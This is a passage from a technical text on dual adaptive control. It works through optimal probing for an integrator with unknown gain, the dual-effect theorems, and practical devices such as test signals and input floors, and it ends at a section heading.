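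The diagnosis has two weaknesses. If the designer has set q to zero but the gain drifts, the log will resemble the middle column while the estimate becomes outdated, so the correlation of the output is a safer check than P. The log also looks the same whether the input has no effect or the controller has never learned its effect, since a large P and a near-zero estimate fit both cases. Passive data cannot distinguish the two, and even when the input does have an effect, leaving it idle can be optimal if gaining the information would add more to the control loss than it later removed.

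## Computing the optimal controller for small problems

Whether leaving the input idle is a mistake depends on what the best possible controller would do with the same information. Bellman's equation defines that controller. Let V_n(y, b̂, P) be the cost-to-go with n steps left, meaning the lowest expected sum of y² that any controller can achieve from that belief state. For the integrator with a constant gain and noise variance 1,

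V_n(y, b̂, P) = min over u of { (y + b̂u)² + P u² + 1 + E[V_(n−1)(y′, b̂′, P′)] }

and V_0 = 0, because nothing after the end of the task counts. The first three terms are the expected squared output at the next step, which is all that a cautious controller minimises. The last term is the average cost of continuing from the belief state that the controller will reach after the next measurement:

y′ = y + b̂u + sε

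b̂′ = b̂ + (P u/s) ε

P′ = P/s²

Here s² = 1 + P u², ε is a standard normal variable, and sε is the prediction error. The same ε appears in the first two lines because one measurement determines both the new output and the new estimate. An input can therefore move the output in the wrong direction and, by doing so, give the controller a lot of information about the gain.

### Two steps worked out

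With one step left, the last term is zero, so the best input is the cautious one and the cost-to-go is V_1 = 1 + y²P/(b̂² + P). With two steps left, the cost of a trial input is the cost of the next step plus the average of V_1 over ε.

In the running example (y = 1, b̂ = 0.1, P = 1), a trial input of −0.5 reduces P to 0.8 whatever the value of ε. If ε = 1, the output rises to 2.07, the estimate falls to −0.35, and the expected cost of the last step is 4.72. If ε = −1, the output falls to −0.17, the estimate rises to 0.55, and the expected cost is 1.02. Averaging this cost over the normal distribution of ε gives 2.643. The same calculation for other inputs gives the following costs.

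| First input | Expected y², first step | Expected y², second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 101.000 | 1.993 | 102.993 |
| −1 | 2.810 | 2.334 | 5.144 |
| −0.5 | 2.153 | 2.643 | 4.796 |
| −0.1 | 1.990 | 2.971 | 4.961 |
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.980 | 4.980 |
| 0.3 | 2.151 | 2.765 | 4.916 |

The best first input is about −0.51, roughly five times the cautious input. It lowers the total cost by only about 3 per cent, because just one later step remains in which to use the information. Like the cost that Klenske and Hennig sampled, the total cost has a minimum on each side of zero. The one near +0.34 is shallower, but that input still does better than the cautious input, even though it is probably in the wrong direction.

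If the estimate is exactly zero, the trade is easier to see. With y = 1 and P = 1, the expected total over two steps is

4 + u² + E[ε²/(1 + u²ε²)]

Probing adds the u² term at the first step. The last term is 1 when u = 0 and falls as |u| grows, because a larger input gives a better estimate of the gain, which improves control at the second step. The total has its minimum of 4.87 at u = ±0.43, compared with 5 for the cautious controller, which applies u = 0.

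At b̂ = 0 the two minima are equally deep. A slightly positive estimate makes the minimum at negative u deeper, and a slightly negative estimate makes the one at positive u deeper. The best input therefore jumps from about +0.43 to −0.43 as the estimate rises through zero, whereas the cautious input passes smoothly through zero.

### Working backwards on a grid

With more than one step left, no simple formula gives the best input for every belief state, so the computer has to build a table. In a 2020 lecture, Åström sets out the procedure for the integrator, which amounts to this:

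1. Choose a grid of belief states and store V_1 at each point, using the formula for the cautious controller.
2. At each grid point, try an input. For a range of values of ε, compute the next belief state, estimate V_1 there by interpolation between grid points, and average the results with normal weights.
3. Add the expected squared output at the next step. Repeat for other inputs, and store the lowest total together with the input that achieves it.
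4. The stored totals are V_2. Use them in place of V_1 to compute V_3, and continue back to the start of the task.

The stored inputs make up the optimal controller. All the heavy computation happens before the task begins. During operation, the controller updates y, b̂ and P after each measurement and looks up the input stored for those values and the number of steps left.

Three numbers describe the belief state, but for a constant gain two are enough. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the scaled variables are

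η = y/σ,  β = b̂/√P,  μ = u√P/σ

The output is now measured in units of the noise's standard deviation, and the estimate in units of its own standard deviation. In these variables the Bellman equation no longer contains P, so one solution works for every value of P. For example, b̂ = 0.01 with P = 0.01 gives the same β and the same best μ as the running example. The best input with two steps left is ten times as large, about −5.1.

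This reduction fails when the gain drifts. The drift variance q introduces another scale, so the best input depends on the size of P relative to q, and the grid needs a third dimension.

The Lund computation mapped each variable to the interval from 0 to 1 and used a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 points. If the program tries 100 inputs at each point and averages over 20 values of ε, it needs about 33 million interpolations for each step back, and nearly a billion for a horizon of thirty steps. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss report in *Dual MPC for FIR Systems* that Åström and Helmersson used 180 hours of processor time for that horizon. A modern laptop could probably do the same computation in minutes.

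### The curse of dimensionality

Faster computers help much less when the plant has more unknown parameters, because every number added to the belief state multiplies the size of the grid. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. With two unknown parameters, the belief state contains two estimates, two variances and a covariance. With k parameters, it contains k estimates and k(k + 1)/2 entries of the covariance matrix, in addition to the recent outputs and inputs on which the next output depends.

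The table assumes 128 values for each number. The model with four unknown parameters predicts the next output from the last two outputs and the last two inputs.

| Plant | Numbers in the belief state | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, constant gain, scaled | 2 | 16,384 |
| Integrator, drifting gain | 3 | 2.1 million |
| y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), a and b unknown | 6 | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| Two output weights and two input weights unknown | 17 | 6.6 × 10³⁵ |

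At eight bytes per value, the table for the plant with unknown a and b would occupy about 35 terabytes for each step of the horizon. Scaling can remove a dimension here too, and a coarser grid makes the table smaller. But even with only ten grid values for each number, the four-parameter plant, which is very simple by industrial standards, needs 10¹⁷ points.

These counts rely on the controller's belief about the parameters staying normal, so that a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. David Mayne observed in 1963, as Åström recounts in the 1975 survey, that the belief stays normal even though feedback makes the output a nonlinear function of past noise, and therefore not normally distributed. This holds when the noise is independent and normal and the model is linear in its unknown weights. In other cases, the belief state can be an entire probability distribution, which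 no finite table of this kind can represent exactly. A gain with only two possible values is an easier exception, because one probability describes the whole belief.

Åström writes that the intense interest in nonlinear stochastic control during the 1960s ended in despair mainly because of the storage needed for the cost function. The survey quotes W. M. Wonham's 1968 verdict that subtle changes in control logic could achieve little more if computing capacity and control force were fixed. Åström was less dismissive, because solutions to small problems could show designers what a good approximation should do.

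### The first numerical solutions

By 1975, researchers had solved a handful of such problems. Åström put the limit at one or at most two unknown parameters and named three studies. J. J. Florentin published a solution for a simple Bayesian system in 1962. Bohlin, at IBM's Nordic Laboratory, treated the problem in *Optimal Dual Control of a Simple Process with Unknown Gain* (1969). Åström and Wittenmark solved another special case in their 1971 paper, which also contains the cautious law for several parameters. Sternby's dual control problem of 1976 is one of the few with an analytical solution.

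Åström concluded from the early computations that the optimal controller differed most from the cautious and certainty-equivalence controllers when the gain changed sign. During a sign change, β, the gain estimate divided by its standard deviation, passes through small values. He also concluded that, in simulations, the optimal controller avoided both turn-off and the very large inputs of certainty equivalence.

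### The optimal law for the integrator

*Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* describes an optimal dual controller in the most detail. It treats a constant gain and introduces a way of plotting the control law that makes it easy to compare with the two simpler controllers. The cautious input is the certainty-equivalence input times the shrinkage factor, which depends only on β. The ratio of the optimal input to the certainty-equivalence input also depends on the output and the number of steps left.

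Åström's lecture shows the computed law for horizons of 3 and 30 steps. For long horizons and positive η and β, the law is close to the fitted formula

μ = −[ η(0.56 + β)/(2.2 + 0.08β + β²) + 1.9/(1.7 + β⁴) ]

If the output or the estimate is negative, the input changes sign accordingly. The first term is feedback, since it is proportional to the output. The second term is a probe whose size does not depend on the size of the output. It is about 1.1σ/√P when the estimate is very uncertain, and it shrinks quickly once the estimate exceeds about one standard deviation.

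With y = 1, P = 1 and noise variance 1, the three controllers choose these inputs:

| Estimate b̂ | Certainty equivalence | Cautious | Optimal, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −0.10 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.40 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.50 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

In the running example, the optimal input is about −0.1 with one step left, −0.51 with two, and −1.4 with many. An input of −1.4 raises the expected squared output at the next step from 1.99 to 3.7 and reduces P from 1 to about a third, whereas the cautious input leaves P almost unchanged. The optimal input of −1.4 is still only a seventh of the certainty-equivalence input, which would give more precision than the controller can use.

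In the table row where the estimate equals its standard deviation, the optimal controller uses a larger input than either the cautious or the certainty-equivalence controller. Dual control is therefore not simply a compromise between the two. If the estimate were right, the certainty-equivalence input would move the output to its target, and the optimal input would overshoot it in order to learn more.

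Probing matters most when the gain estimate is poor and the output is fairly close to its target. When the output is far from the target, ordinary feedback already produces an informative input. For example, at y = 10 and b̂ = 1, the cautious input is −5 and the optimal input is about −5.5, while certainty equivalence would apply −10. Close to the target, the cautious input is almost zero, but the optimal controller still disturbs the output to learn the gain, because noise will soon move the output away and correcting it will require a better estimate.

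The jump found in the two-step calculation grows with the horizon. At y = 1, the fitted formula gives an input near −1.4 when the estimate is just above zero and near +1.4 when it is just below. In his lecture, Åström points to a jump in the computed law as a key to understanding probing. Because of the jump, a smooth correction to the cautious law cannot reproduce the optimal law near a zero estimate. Any approximation has to choose the sign of the input there, even when there is almost no evidence for that choice.

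The lecture also compares cautious and dual control when the gain drifts. In one simulation from Lund, the gain varied by a factor of ten and changed sign halfway through 4,000 steps. The dual controller probed well before the reversal, alternated between probing and caution while the gain passed through zero, and had little difficulty controlling the output.

### Replacing the grid with an approximation

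A controller visits only a few of the possible belief states, and the cost-to-go usually varies smoothly between them. Approximate dynamic programming uses one or both of these facts to avoid a full grid.

Cervin used approximate policy iteration for the integrator with a time-varying gain. Policy iteration starts with a control law and estimates its cost-to-go from each belief state. It then improves the law by choosing, at each belief state, the input that minimises the next cost plus this cost-to-go, and repeats the process with the improved law. Cervin represented the cost-to-go as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions centred at different points (a radial basis function network), so the computer stores a set of weights instead of a value for every grid point. The resulting dual controller is suboptimal, and its quality depends on how well the Gaussian functions can represent the cost-to-go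 where the best input changes abruptly.

*Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* solves the Bellman equation only at belief states that arise in practice, which it collects by simulating the plant under several different controllers. A local approximation estimates the values between these points, with a penalty to keep the estimates reliable. The worked example is again an integrating process with an unknown gain.

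If all the starting controllers in such a scheme turn off, the data will contain few belief states that follow a strong probe, and a penalty on unfamiliar regions could lead the improved controller to avoid probing. Including certainty equivalence among the starting controllers would help, because its inputs are large.

Heirung and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Lee and Lee that works on the same principle, and a 2010 method by Bayard and Schumitzky that combines forward dynamic programming with sampled beliefs. Heirung and colleagues conclude from both that even fairly simple dual control problems need advanced solution methods. At the end of a 2018 lecture, Åström asked whether neural networks could avoid the curse of dimensionality and whether a controller could learn when to probe.

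### Guarantees for an endless task

All these computations assume that repeating the backward step converges to a meaningful result. For a task with no end, the sum of future costs can be infinite, so theorists usually multiply the cost k steps ahead by αᵏ, where the discount factor α is below 1. Kiefer and Nyarko established the theory for bounded costs and a bounded range of inputs. Wang and colleagues extended it to quadratic costs, which have no upper bound, in their 2026 paper on dynamic programming.

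Their plant is a static regression, in which the output depends on the current input and noise but not on earlier outputs. The belief state therefore consists only of the estimates m and their covariance P. The proof rests on the quantity

v = 1 + |m|² + trace(P)

where the trace is the sum of the variances. Whatever input the controller chooses, the expected value of v after the next measurement equals its present value. With one parameter, the reason is easy to check. A measurement lowers P by a certain amount, and the new estimate has exactly that amount of variance around the old one. Learning turns uncertainty about the parameter into movement of the estimate, and the sum stays the same on average.

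Because v cannot grow on average, we can use it to scale costs that grow without limit. Applying one backward step to two different guesses of the cost-to-go shrinks the largest difference between them, measured relative to v, by at least the factor α. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution among cost functions that grow no faster than v, and repeated backward steps converge to it from any non-negative starting guess in that class. With α = 0.5, twenty steps reduce the initial error at least a millionfold.

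Wang and colleagues also proved that there is an optimal control law that does not change with time, and that policy iteration converges. Both kinds of iteration converge despite numerical errors, provided the errors shrink towards zero. An approximation with a fixed number of bumps, like Cervin's, does not generally meet that condition. The theorem does not cover the integrator in any case, because the integrator's output carries over from one step to the next.

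The theorem also applies only when the normal variable ε is replaced by a random variable with a countable set of possible values, mean 0 and variance 1. This turns averages into sums and avoids the problem that, with continuous noise, the minimum over inputs may be a function too irregular to average in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues leave open how much the optimal costs and inputs of this substitute problem differ from those of the original.

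For the integrator, the difference can determine whether the controller probes at all. Suppose ε takes only the values −1 and 1, each with probability 1/2. With b̂ = 0, y = 1 and P = 1, the two-step total becomes 4 + u² + 1/(1 + u²), which is lowest at u = 0, whereas the best input with normal noise is ±0.43. The benefit of probing comes largely from occasional large values of ε, which the two-point variable never takes. Three values work much better. If ε is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each, the best input is ±0.49.

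The paper's numerical example uses the two-point variable, on a grid of 121 estimates by 81 variances, with 401 possible inputs and α = 0.5. The optimal input differed noticeably from the best single-step input when the estimate was small and its variance large, which is also where the integrator's controller probes. The example is less sensitive to the shape of the noise than the integrator because its cost, (u − m)² + m² + 2P, penalises uncertainty directly. With two steps left, the expected future cost depends on the input only through the new P, and P is the same for any noise with the right variance. In the integrator, P affects the cost only through later control errors, so computing its optimal law requires enough values of ε to represent the large surprises.

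## Deciding whether probing can repay its cost

The optimal controller for the integrator probes because a better estimate of the gain reduces later errors by more than the error the probe introduces. In other plants, the input may not affect what the controller learns, or the extra knowledge may be useless. Computing the optimal controller would show whether probing is worthwhile, but nobody can do that for most plants. Before adding probing, the designer can use some tests that take less computation to rule it out or put an upper bound on its benefit.

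### Whether the input affects later estimates

Probing is pointless if the controller ends up equally uncertain whatever input it applies. The exact condition uses the estimation error, the difference between the plant's state (including any unknown parameters) and its expected value given all the data so far. The control has no dual effect of order r if, for every sequence of past inputs, the rth moments of this error are the same as they would be with the same noise and no input. For r = 2, these moments form the error covariance matrix, which is what matters for a quadratic cost.

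The integrator fails this test, since larger inputs leave a smaller P. Suppose instead that the gain is known to be 1, but an unknown constant c disturbs the output:

y(t+1) = y(t) + u(t) + c + e(t)

Subtracting the old output and the input from the new output always leaves c + e. The variance of c therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, whatever the inputs are.

Known coefficients do not guarantee that the input has no such influence, because it can also affect the quality of the measurements. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives an example in which a sensor becomes less accurate as the state x moves away from zero, with noise variance 1 + x². Before the measurement, the state has a variance of 2. If the input keeps the expected state at 0, the measurement reduces this variance to 0.67. If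 the input moves the expected state to 2, the variance falls only to 1.43. (Both figures use the noise variance at the expected state, which is an approximation.)

A communication network can have the same effect. Ramesh, Sandberg and colleagues, in *On the Dual Effect in State-Based Scheduling of Networked Control Systems*, studied schedulers that use the plant's state to decide when to send a measurement to the controller. The input affects the state, so it also affects which measurements arrive. When they removed past inputs from the scheduling rule, certainty equivalence became optimal for the controller, but the scheduler was no longer optimal.

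### The 1974 theorem and its correction

Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem of 1974 applies to plants of the form

x(k+1) = F x(k) + G u(k) + v(k)

where F and G are known and v is noise. The measurements may depend on the state in a nonlinear way. The cost is quadratic, with a weight Q on the state and a weight R on the input. According to the theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every non-negative Q and every positive R if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order.

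The "if" half is correct. The cost-to-go is the sum of a quadratic function of the state and a remainder that depends on the error covariances. The certainty-equivalence input minimises the current cost plus the quadratic part. If no input can change the covariances, the remainder is constant, so the same input also minimises the total. Probing therefore has no benefit for the plant with the unknown disturbance c.

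The mistake is in the "only if" half. If certainty equivalence is optimal for every R, then either the remainder does not depend on the input, or its minimum lies at the certainty-equivalence input. Bar-Shalom and Tse dismissed the second possibility because that input changes with R at the current step, while the remainder does not. But *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) points out that the input is a multiple of the state estimate. Changing R changes only the multiple, so when the estimate is zero, the input is zero for every R. The remainder can then depend on the input and still have its minimum at the certainty-equivalence input.

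Their counterexample has a scalar state with initial mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor that works only every second step. At step 1 the sensor reports nothing, so the estimate and the certainty-equivalence input are both zero. At step 2 it reports only whether the state is positive or negative. With F = G = 1 and noise variance 1, the state at step 2 has mean u and variance 2 before this report. If u = 0, the two signs are equally likely, and the report reduces the variance to 0.73. If u = 3, the sign is positive 98 per cent of the time, and the report reduces the variance only to 1.79 on average. The input therefore has a dual effect, but zero is the best input for both control and learning. Certainty equivalence is also optimal for the next input, because it is the last.

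For plants of this form, probing can help only if there is a dual effect, and even then it may not. Derpich and Yüksel also replaced the original condition with a weaker one that still guarantees that certainty equivalence is optimal. It compares average error covariances only across a set of control laws that includes the optimal one and certainty equivalence, rather than across all inputs. In one of their examples, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a certain range and noisy outside it. Certainty equivalence never drives the state out of that range, so it remains optimal, even though a very large input would make later estimates worse.

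The theorem does not cover the integrator, because an unknown gain multiplies the input. The evidence against certainty equivalence for the integrator comes from direct calculations, such as the two-step case.

### Whether better estimates lower future costs

Even when an input improves the estimate, the improvement may not reduce any later cost. Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens for the plant y = θu + e, in their October 2026 paper on certainty equivalence. The belief about θ has mean m and variance P. As in the integrator, an input lowers the variance by η = P²u²/(1 + P u²) and moves the mean by a random amount with variance η. If J(m, P) is the cost-to-go, a small η changes its expected value by approximately

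η (½ ∂²J/∂m² − ∂J/∂P)

The first term comes from the movement of the estimate and the second from the lower variance. They cancel for every belief when

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the one-dimensional heat equation, with P in place of time and m in place of position. Wang and colleagues proved that, for smooth cost functions that do not grow too fast, the expected cost-to-go is independent of the input exactly when this equation holds. Even then, the input changes the belief, so the 1974 condition fails.

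For example, suppose a penalty of θ² is incurred later and no later input can change it. Its expected value is m² + P, which is 1.01 when m = 0.1 and P = 1. An input of size 1 halves P but raises the average of m² from 0.01 to 0.51, so the expected penalty is still 1.01. The controller has learned something about the penalty but cannot reduce it.

Suppose the unknown parameter θ has mean m = 0.1 and variance P = 1, and the immediate cost is (u − θ)², so the best single-step input is m. If the cost-to-go is m² + P, no input changes its expected value, and the best input is still 0.1, the certainty-equivalence value. If the cost-to-go is m² + 2P, an input that halves P lowers its expected value from 2.01 to 1.51. The best input is then about 0.40, because the larger input reduces the expected cost-to-go by more than it raises the immediate cost.

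The solutions of the heat equation are the cost functions that equal the average, over the current belief, of the task's cost if θ were known. Any other cost-to-go is this average plus a second term, which is zero when P = 0 and provides the whole incentive to probe. For an exact optimal cost-to-go, the second term is the extra cost of not knowing θ.

A similar comparison gives a quick upper limit on the value of probing in other plants. In the running example, a controller that knew the gain would have an expected total of 2 over two steps, and the cautious controller's total is 4.96, so learning can reduce the total by at most 2.96. This limit is loose, since the best two-step controller reduces the total by only about 0.17. But if the limit is small for a given plant, the designer can rule out probing without further analysis.

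Information can also lose its value once the estimate is good enough. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the future cost depends only on how far P exceeds a tolerance, so further probing has no benefit once P is below it.

With a cost-to-go of m² + ½P, the formula implies that information is harmful. An exact optimal cost-to-go for this plant cannot have that property, because the controller could ignore the new measurement. If an approximate cost function penalises information, the designer should suspect the approximation.

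The result is narrower than the 1974 theorem in other respects. It covers one step of Bellman's equation, for a static plant and an immediate cost that certainty equivalence already minimises. Wang and colleagues did not show that the heat equation holds at every step of a realistic task, and it probably does not in most tasks where the estimate matters.

### When the best experiment is none

The remaining possibility is that information has some value but costs too much to acquire. Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, found the exact boundary for one such problem. The controller applies an action a(t) continuously and observes a signal that changes at the rate h·a(t), plus noise of unit intensity. The gain h is unknown, and the loss is

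½ ∫ |a(t) + h|² dt

The ideal action is −h. Three numbers define the problem:

- H is the largest possible size of h, which the designer knows in advance.
- T is the length of the task.
- d is the number of components of h, and so the number of separate inputs. They all share one measured signal.

The aim is to make the expected loss as small as possible for the worst h of size H or less. Taking no action gives a worst-case loss of TH²/2. Jia proved that no strategy can do better if and only if

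H⁴T ≤ d²/2

With one input, H = 0.8 and T = 1, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.5, so the best strategy is to do nothing, with a worst-case loss of 0.32. If the task lasts twice as long (T = 2), the left side rises to 0.82, and some strategy that experiments has a lower worst-case loss than inaction. The two sides are equal at T = 1.22. With two inputs and T = 2, the right side rises to 2 and inaction is again the best strategy, because the same total gain is spread over two unknown components.

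The proof compares what an action costs with the most it can earn. Take d = 1 and T = 1, and suppose that h is either H or −H with equal probability. If E is the expected total of a² over the task, the expected loss is at least

H²/2 + (½ − H²/√2) E

Using control energy E adds E/2 to the loss. Learning the sign of h lets the controller push in the right direction, but because the information comes from that same energy, the resulting reduction in loss is at most H²E/√2. The net change in loss is therefore at least E(1/2 − H²/√2). At H = 0.8 the bracket is 0.047, so probing increases the loss. A smaller probe doesn't help, because both terms are proportional to E. At H = 0.9 the bracket is −0.073, so this bound no longer rules out a net benefit.

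Just above the boundary, probing reduces the loss very little. At H = 0.85, about 1 per cent above the critical value of 0.841, Jia's bounds limit the improvement to 0.0008 on a loss of 0.361. Close to the boundary, halving the distance to it reduces the improvement roughly sixteenfold. A designer whose problem lies just above the boundary would have little reason to build anything more complicated than an idle controller.

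The boundary also depends on how often the task is repeated. Jia considers a plant that restarts from zero in each of N episodes, with a cost on both the final state and the input. If the final cost is log cosh x, which grows like |x| for large x, the critical gain for a single episode with one input is 0.841. For large N it is about 1.27/N^¼, or 0.13 for 10,000 episodes. What the controller learns early is useful in every later episode, so learning is worthwhile at much smaller gains.

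An idle controller below this boundary looks the same in the logs as one in turn-off, because in both cases the input stays near zero and the uncertainty remains. But the cautious controller is idle because it is short-sighted, and it would choose the same input if a thousand steps remained. Jia compares inaction with every strategy for the whole task, including those that experiment first and use the knowledge later, and inaction stops being the best choice once the task is long enough.

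The formula does not apply to the integrator. It was derived for a loss that depends directly on the distance between the action and −h, whereas an idle integrator accumulates errors, which makes learning more valuable. The worst-case criterion also matters, because a designer with good reason to think that h is positive could act on that belief and expect to do better on average than by doing nothing.

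### Problems dominated by caution or by probing

For plants too large for exact results, Bar-Shalom proposed a rougher test in 1981. It uses an approximation that divides the expected cost into a deterministic part, a caution part for uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce, and a probing part for uncertainty that it can. The largest part determines the class of the problem:

| Largest part of the cost | What it implies |
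|---|---|
| Deterministic | Certainty equivalence is nearly optimal |
| Caution | Uncertainty is costly, but learning during the task will not remove much of it |
| Probing | A dual controller may bring a large improvement |

Wonham had argued about ten years earlier that allowing for randomness improves feedback control only marginally unless the disturbances are very large, in which case the system is useless anyway. Bar-Shalom matched these two situations to the deterministic and caution classes, and looked for examples of the third class.

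One example was an interception problem with six unknown parameters and 20 steps. Only the final miss distance carried a large penalty, so the controller could experiment on the way with little penalty. Probing accounted for about 80 per cent of the estimated cost at the first step. In simulations, a dual controller had reduced the cost by about 85 per cent compared with certainty equivalence, although there were only 20 runs.

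In two models of the US economy, the controller chose government spending over seven quarters to keep output, investment and consumption near their targets. Caution dominated the control problem in the smaller model, which had five uncertain parameters, while the problem was essentially deterministic in the more elaborate model, which had three. Probing was negligible in both. Economists had fitted both models to the same data, so a problem's class evidently depends on the designer's model and its stated uncertainty as well as on the system.

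Whether probing is worthwhile also depends on the cost function. In a two-step problem with an unknown gain, Bar-Shalom varied only the weight on the final state. With a weight of 10, the total cost had two separate minima, a sign that probing mattered. With a weight of 1, it had a single minimum close to the certainty-equivalence input, because the penalty for missing the target was too small to justify much effort to learn the gain.

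Bar-Shalom admitted that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy, and the shares are only as accurate as the second-order approximation used to calculate them. But they take much less computation than a full set of simulations, and a designer can recalculate them for several plausible models and cost weights to see whether the class changes.

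## Adding test signals and lower limits on the input

If probing looks worthwhile, a designer can keep the cautious controller and force it to act, for example by adding a test signal or setting a lower limit on the size of the input. The designer then has to choose the size of the signal or the limit, whereas in the optimal controller the cost function determines the amount of probing.

### Perturbations

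The most direct method is to add a test signal to the cautious input. The estimator uses the total input, so it needs no change. Ritschel suggests a pseudo-random binary sequence, which jumps between +A and −A in a pattern that looks random but repeats, for example every 127 steps. Each step adds u² to 1/P, so when the input range is limited, this sequence supplies twice as much information as a sine wave with the same peak.

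In the running example (y = 1, b̂ = 0.1, P = 1), a signal with A = 0.5 turns the cautious input of −0.099 into either −0.599 or 0.401. The expected squared output at the next step rises from 1.99 to 2.24, and P falls to 0.80 on average.

The amplitude A determines how fast the controller learns and how much the test signal disturbs the output. If we ignore the cautious input and any drift, lowering P from 1 to 0.1 takes 36 steps at A = 0.5 but 4 at A = 1.5. If the gain is 2, the larger signal moves the output by three standard deviations of the noise at every step, which may be more than the product can tolerate. The designer therefore needs a rough estimate of the largest plausible gain before choosing A.

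Bandwidth depends on how long the signal stays at each level. In an integrator with a gain of 1, an input of 0.5 held for ten steps moves the output by 5 unless the controller reacts, and a turned-off controller hardly reacts. Switching at every step keeps the movement within 0.5. But fast switching gives little information about slow dynamics. If the plant is y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t) with a = 0.9, a long-held input moves the output 19 times as far as one that alternates at every step, and only a moving output carries information about a. A sensible signal has most of its power at the frequencies where the controller needs an accurate model.

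Running the signal all the time is simple, but it permanently raises the output variance. Once the gain is known to be 1, the controller can remove everything except the noise and the latest perturbation, so A = 0.5 raises the variance from 1 to 1.25. The designer can instead switch the signal on when P exceeds, say, b̂² and off when P has fallen well below it. If the drift variance q has wrongly been set to zero and P stays small, this rule never switches the signal on, so an occasional scheduled test is a useful safeguard.

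*Persistently Exciting Online Feedback Optimization Controller with Minimal Perturbations* (2025) uses a different trigger, for controllers that adjust the input step by step to reduce an objective function. It perturbs an adjustment only when the planned input would not be informative enough. One earlier design also did this, while another added Gaussian noise to every adjustment.

### A floor under the input

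An input floor leaves the cautious input alone if it is large enough. Otherwise the controller applies the minimum size, with the sign of the cautious input. With a floor of 0.5, the input in the running example is −0.5, and P falls from 1 to 0.8. The expected squared output is 2.153 instead of 1.990, an added cost of 0.162. In general the added cost is

(b̂² + P)(u − u_c)²

where u_c is the cautious input. The random signal of the same size gave about the same P but added 0.25, because half the time it pushed against the direction that the estimate favours.

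By coincidence, −0.5 is almost exactly the optimal first input when two steps remain. With many steps left, the optimal input is −1.4, so this lower limit on the input's magnitude would be too small.

Ritschel points out that the floor does not prevent turn-off but only adds a perturbation when it happens. For example, if the gain drifts with q = 0.02, a constant input of size 0.5 brings P down to about 0.29 and holds it there. With b̂ still at 0.1 and y = 1, the cautious input would then be −0.33, which is smaller in magnitude than the floor. The controller therefore keeps using the minimum input until the estimate moves away from zero.

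A fixed floor has other weaknesses:

- If b̂ is exactly zero, so is the cautious input, and it has no sign to copy. Many programming languages return 0 for the sign of 0, which would leave the controller turned off.
- The floor guarantees size but not variation. If an unknown constant c also disturbs the integrator, a steady input of −0.5 reveals only c − 0.5b.
- A floor that suits a small gain is disruptive with a large one. If the gain is 5, every input moves the output by at least 2.5, even when the output is only 0.1 from its target.

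### Minimum information and ceilings on variance

The designer can limit the uncertainty that remains after the next measurement instead of limiting the input directly. The controller can calculate that uncertainty in advance, so it applies the input that meets the limit and is closest to the cautious input.

One version in Ritschel's course requires the trace of the inverse of P to be at least M. With a single unknown gain, this means 1/P ≥ M. For M = 2, the controller in the running example must apply an input of −1, and the expected squared output rises to 2.81.

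With several unknown parameters, this limit may not cause any probing. When a and b are both unknown, each measurement adds y² + u² to the trace. A large output therefore satisfies the limit even if the input is zero and the controller learns nothing about the gain. Without drift or forgetting, the trace also never falls, so the limit has no further effect once it is met.

The other version sets an upper limit on the variance of the gain alone. If that variance exceeds b̂², the next measurement must reduce it to a fraction α of its present value. Otherwise the variance must stay below a chosen multiple of b̂². With α = 0.8, the running example again needs an input of size 0.5. The required size grows as P falls, reaching 1.58 at P = 0.1, because reducing a smaller variance by the same proportion takes a larger input.

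The larger inputs do not raise the term P u² in the expected cost, which stays at 0.25 whatever the value of P. If the true gain is 0.9, the estimate rises and the requirement relaxes after a few steps. If the true gain is 0.1, the rule takes about 21 steps to bring P below b̂² and ends with inputs close to 5, but these move the output by only 0.5. The ceiling thus adapts the size of the test input to the gain, which a fixed floor cannot do. It still needs an upper limit on the input, because the required size can keep growing if the input has no effect on the output.

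### Persistent excitation

All these devices aim at a condition called persistent excitation. Let φ again be the vector of recent data that multiplies the unknown parameters. The data are persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a positive number α such that, for every vector v of length 1 and every window of N steps,

sum of (vᵀφ)² ≥ α

Every combination of the parameters must therefore affect the data repeatedly, so a single test at the start of operation is not enough. For one unknown gain, the condition only requires the sum of u² over each window of N steps to be at least a fixed level α, and a lower limit of 0.5 on |u| achieves this with α = 0.25N.

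When a and b are both unknown, the feedback u = −k y fails the condition because k y + u is zero at every step. If the designer adds a test signal, k y + u equals that signal, and its square is A² at every step.

The cost function determines whether the controller needs this information. If the cost depends only on the output, the best feedback gain k makes a − bk zero, and ordinary operation shows whether it is zero. If the cost also penalizes the input, the best k depends on a and b separately. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that in this case even a nearly optimal controller does not generate enough information to find the optimal one.

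The paper also notes that simple exploration schemes are effective but undirected. Suppose an integrator has two inputs with unknown gains, each with variance 1. Accurate knowledge of one gain is enough, since the controller can leave the other input at zero. A test input of size 0.5 on both reduces the variance of the first gain to 0.83. Putting the same energy into the first input alone, at a size of 0.71, reduces it to 0.67. The expected disturbance is about the same, but the undirected test reduces the first gain's variance by half as much.

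*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) makes this precise for a family of tasks. The best exploration maximises a weighted sum of the entries of the information matrix, which for the models here is the sum of φφᵀ. The weights depend on the task and are small for parameters that hardly affect the cost. They also depend on the unknown plant, so the method improves its inputs in stages as the estimates improve. Persistent excitation requires information in every direction, regardless of the task.

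### Forgetting and resetting the covariance

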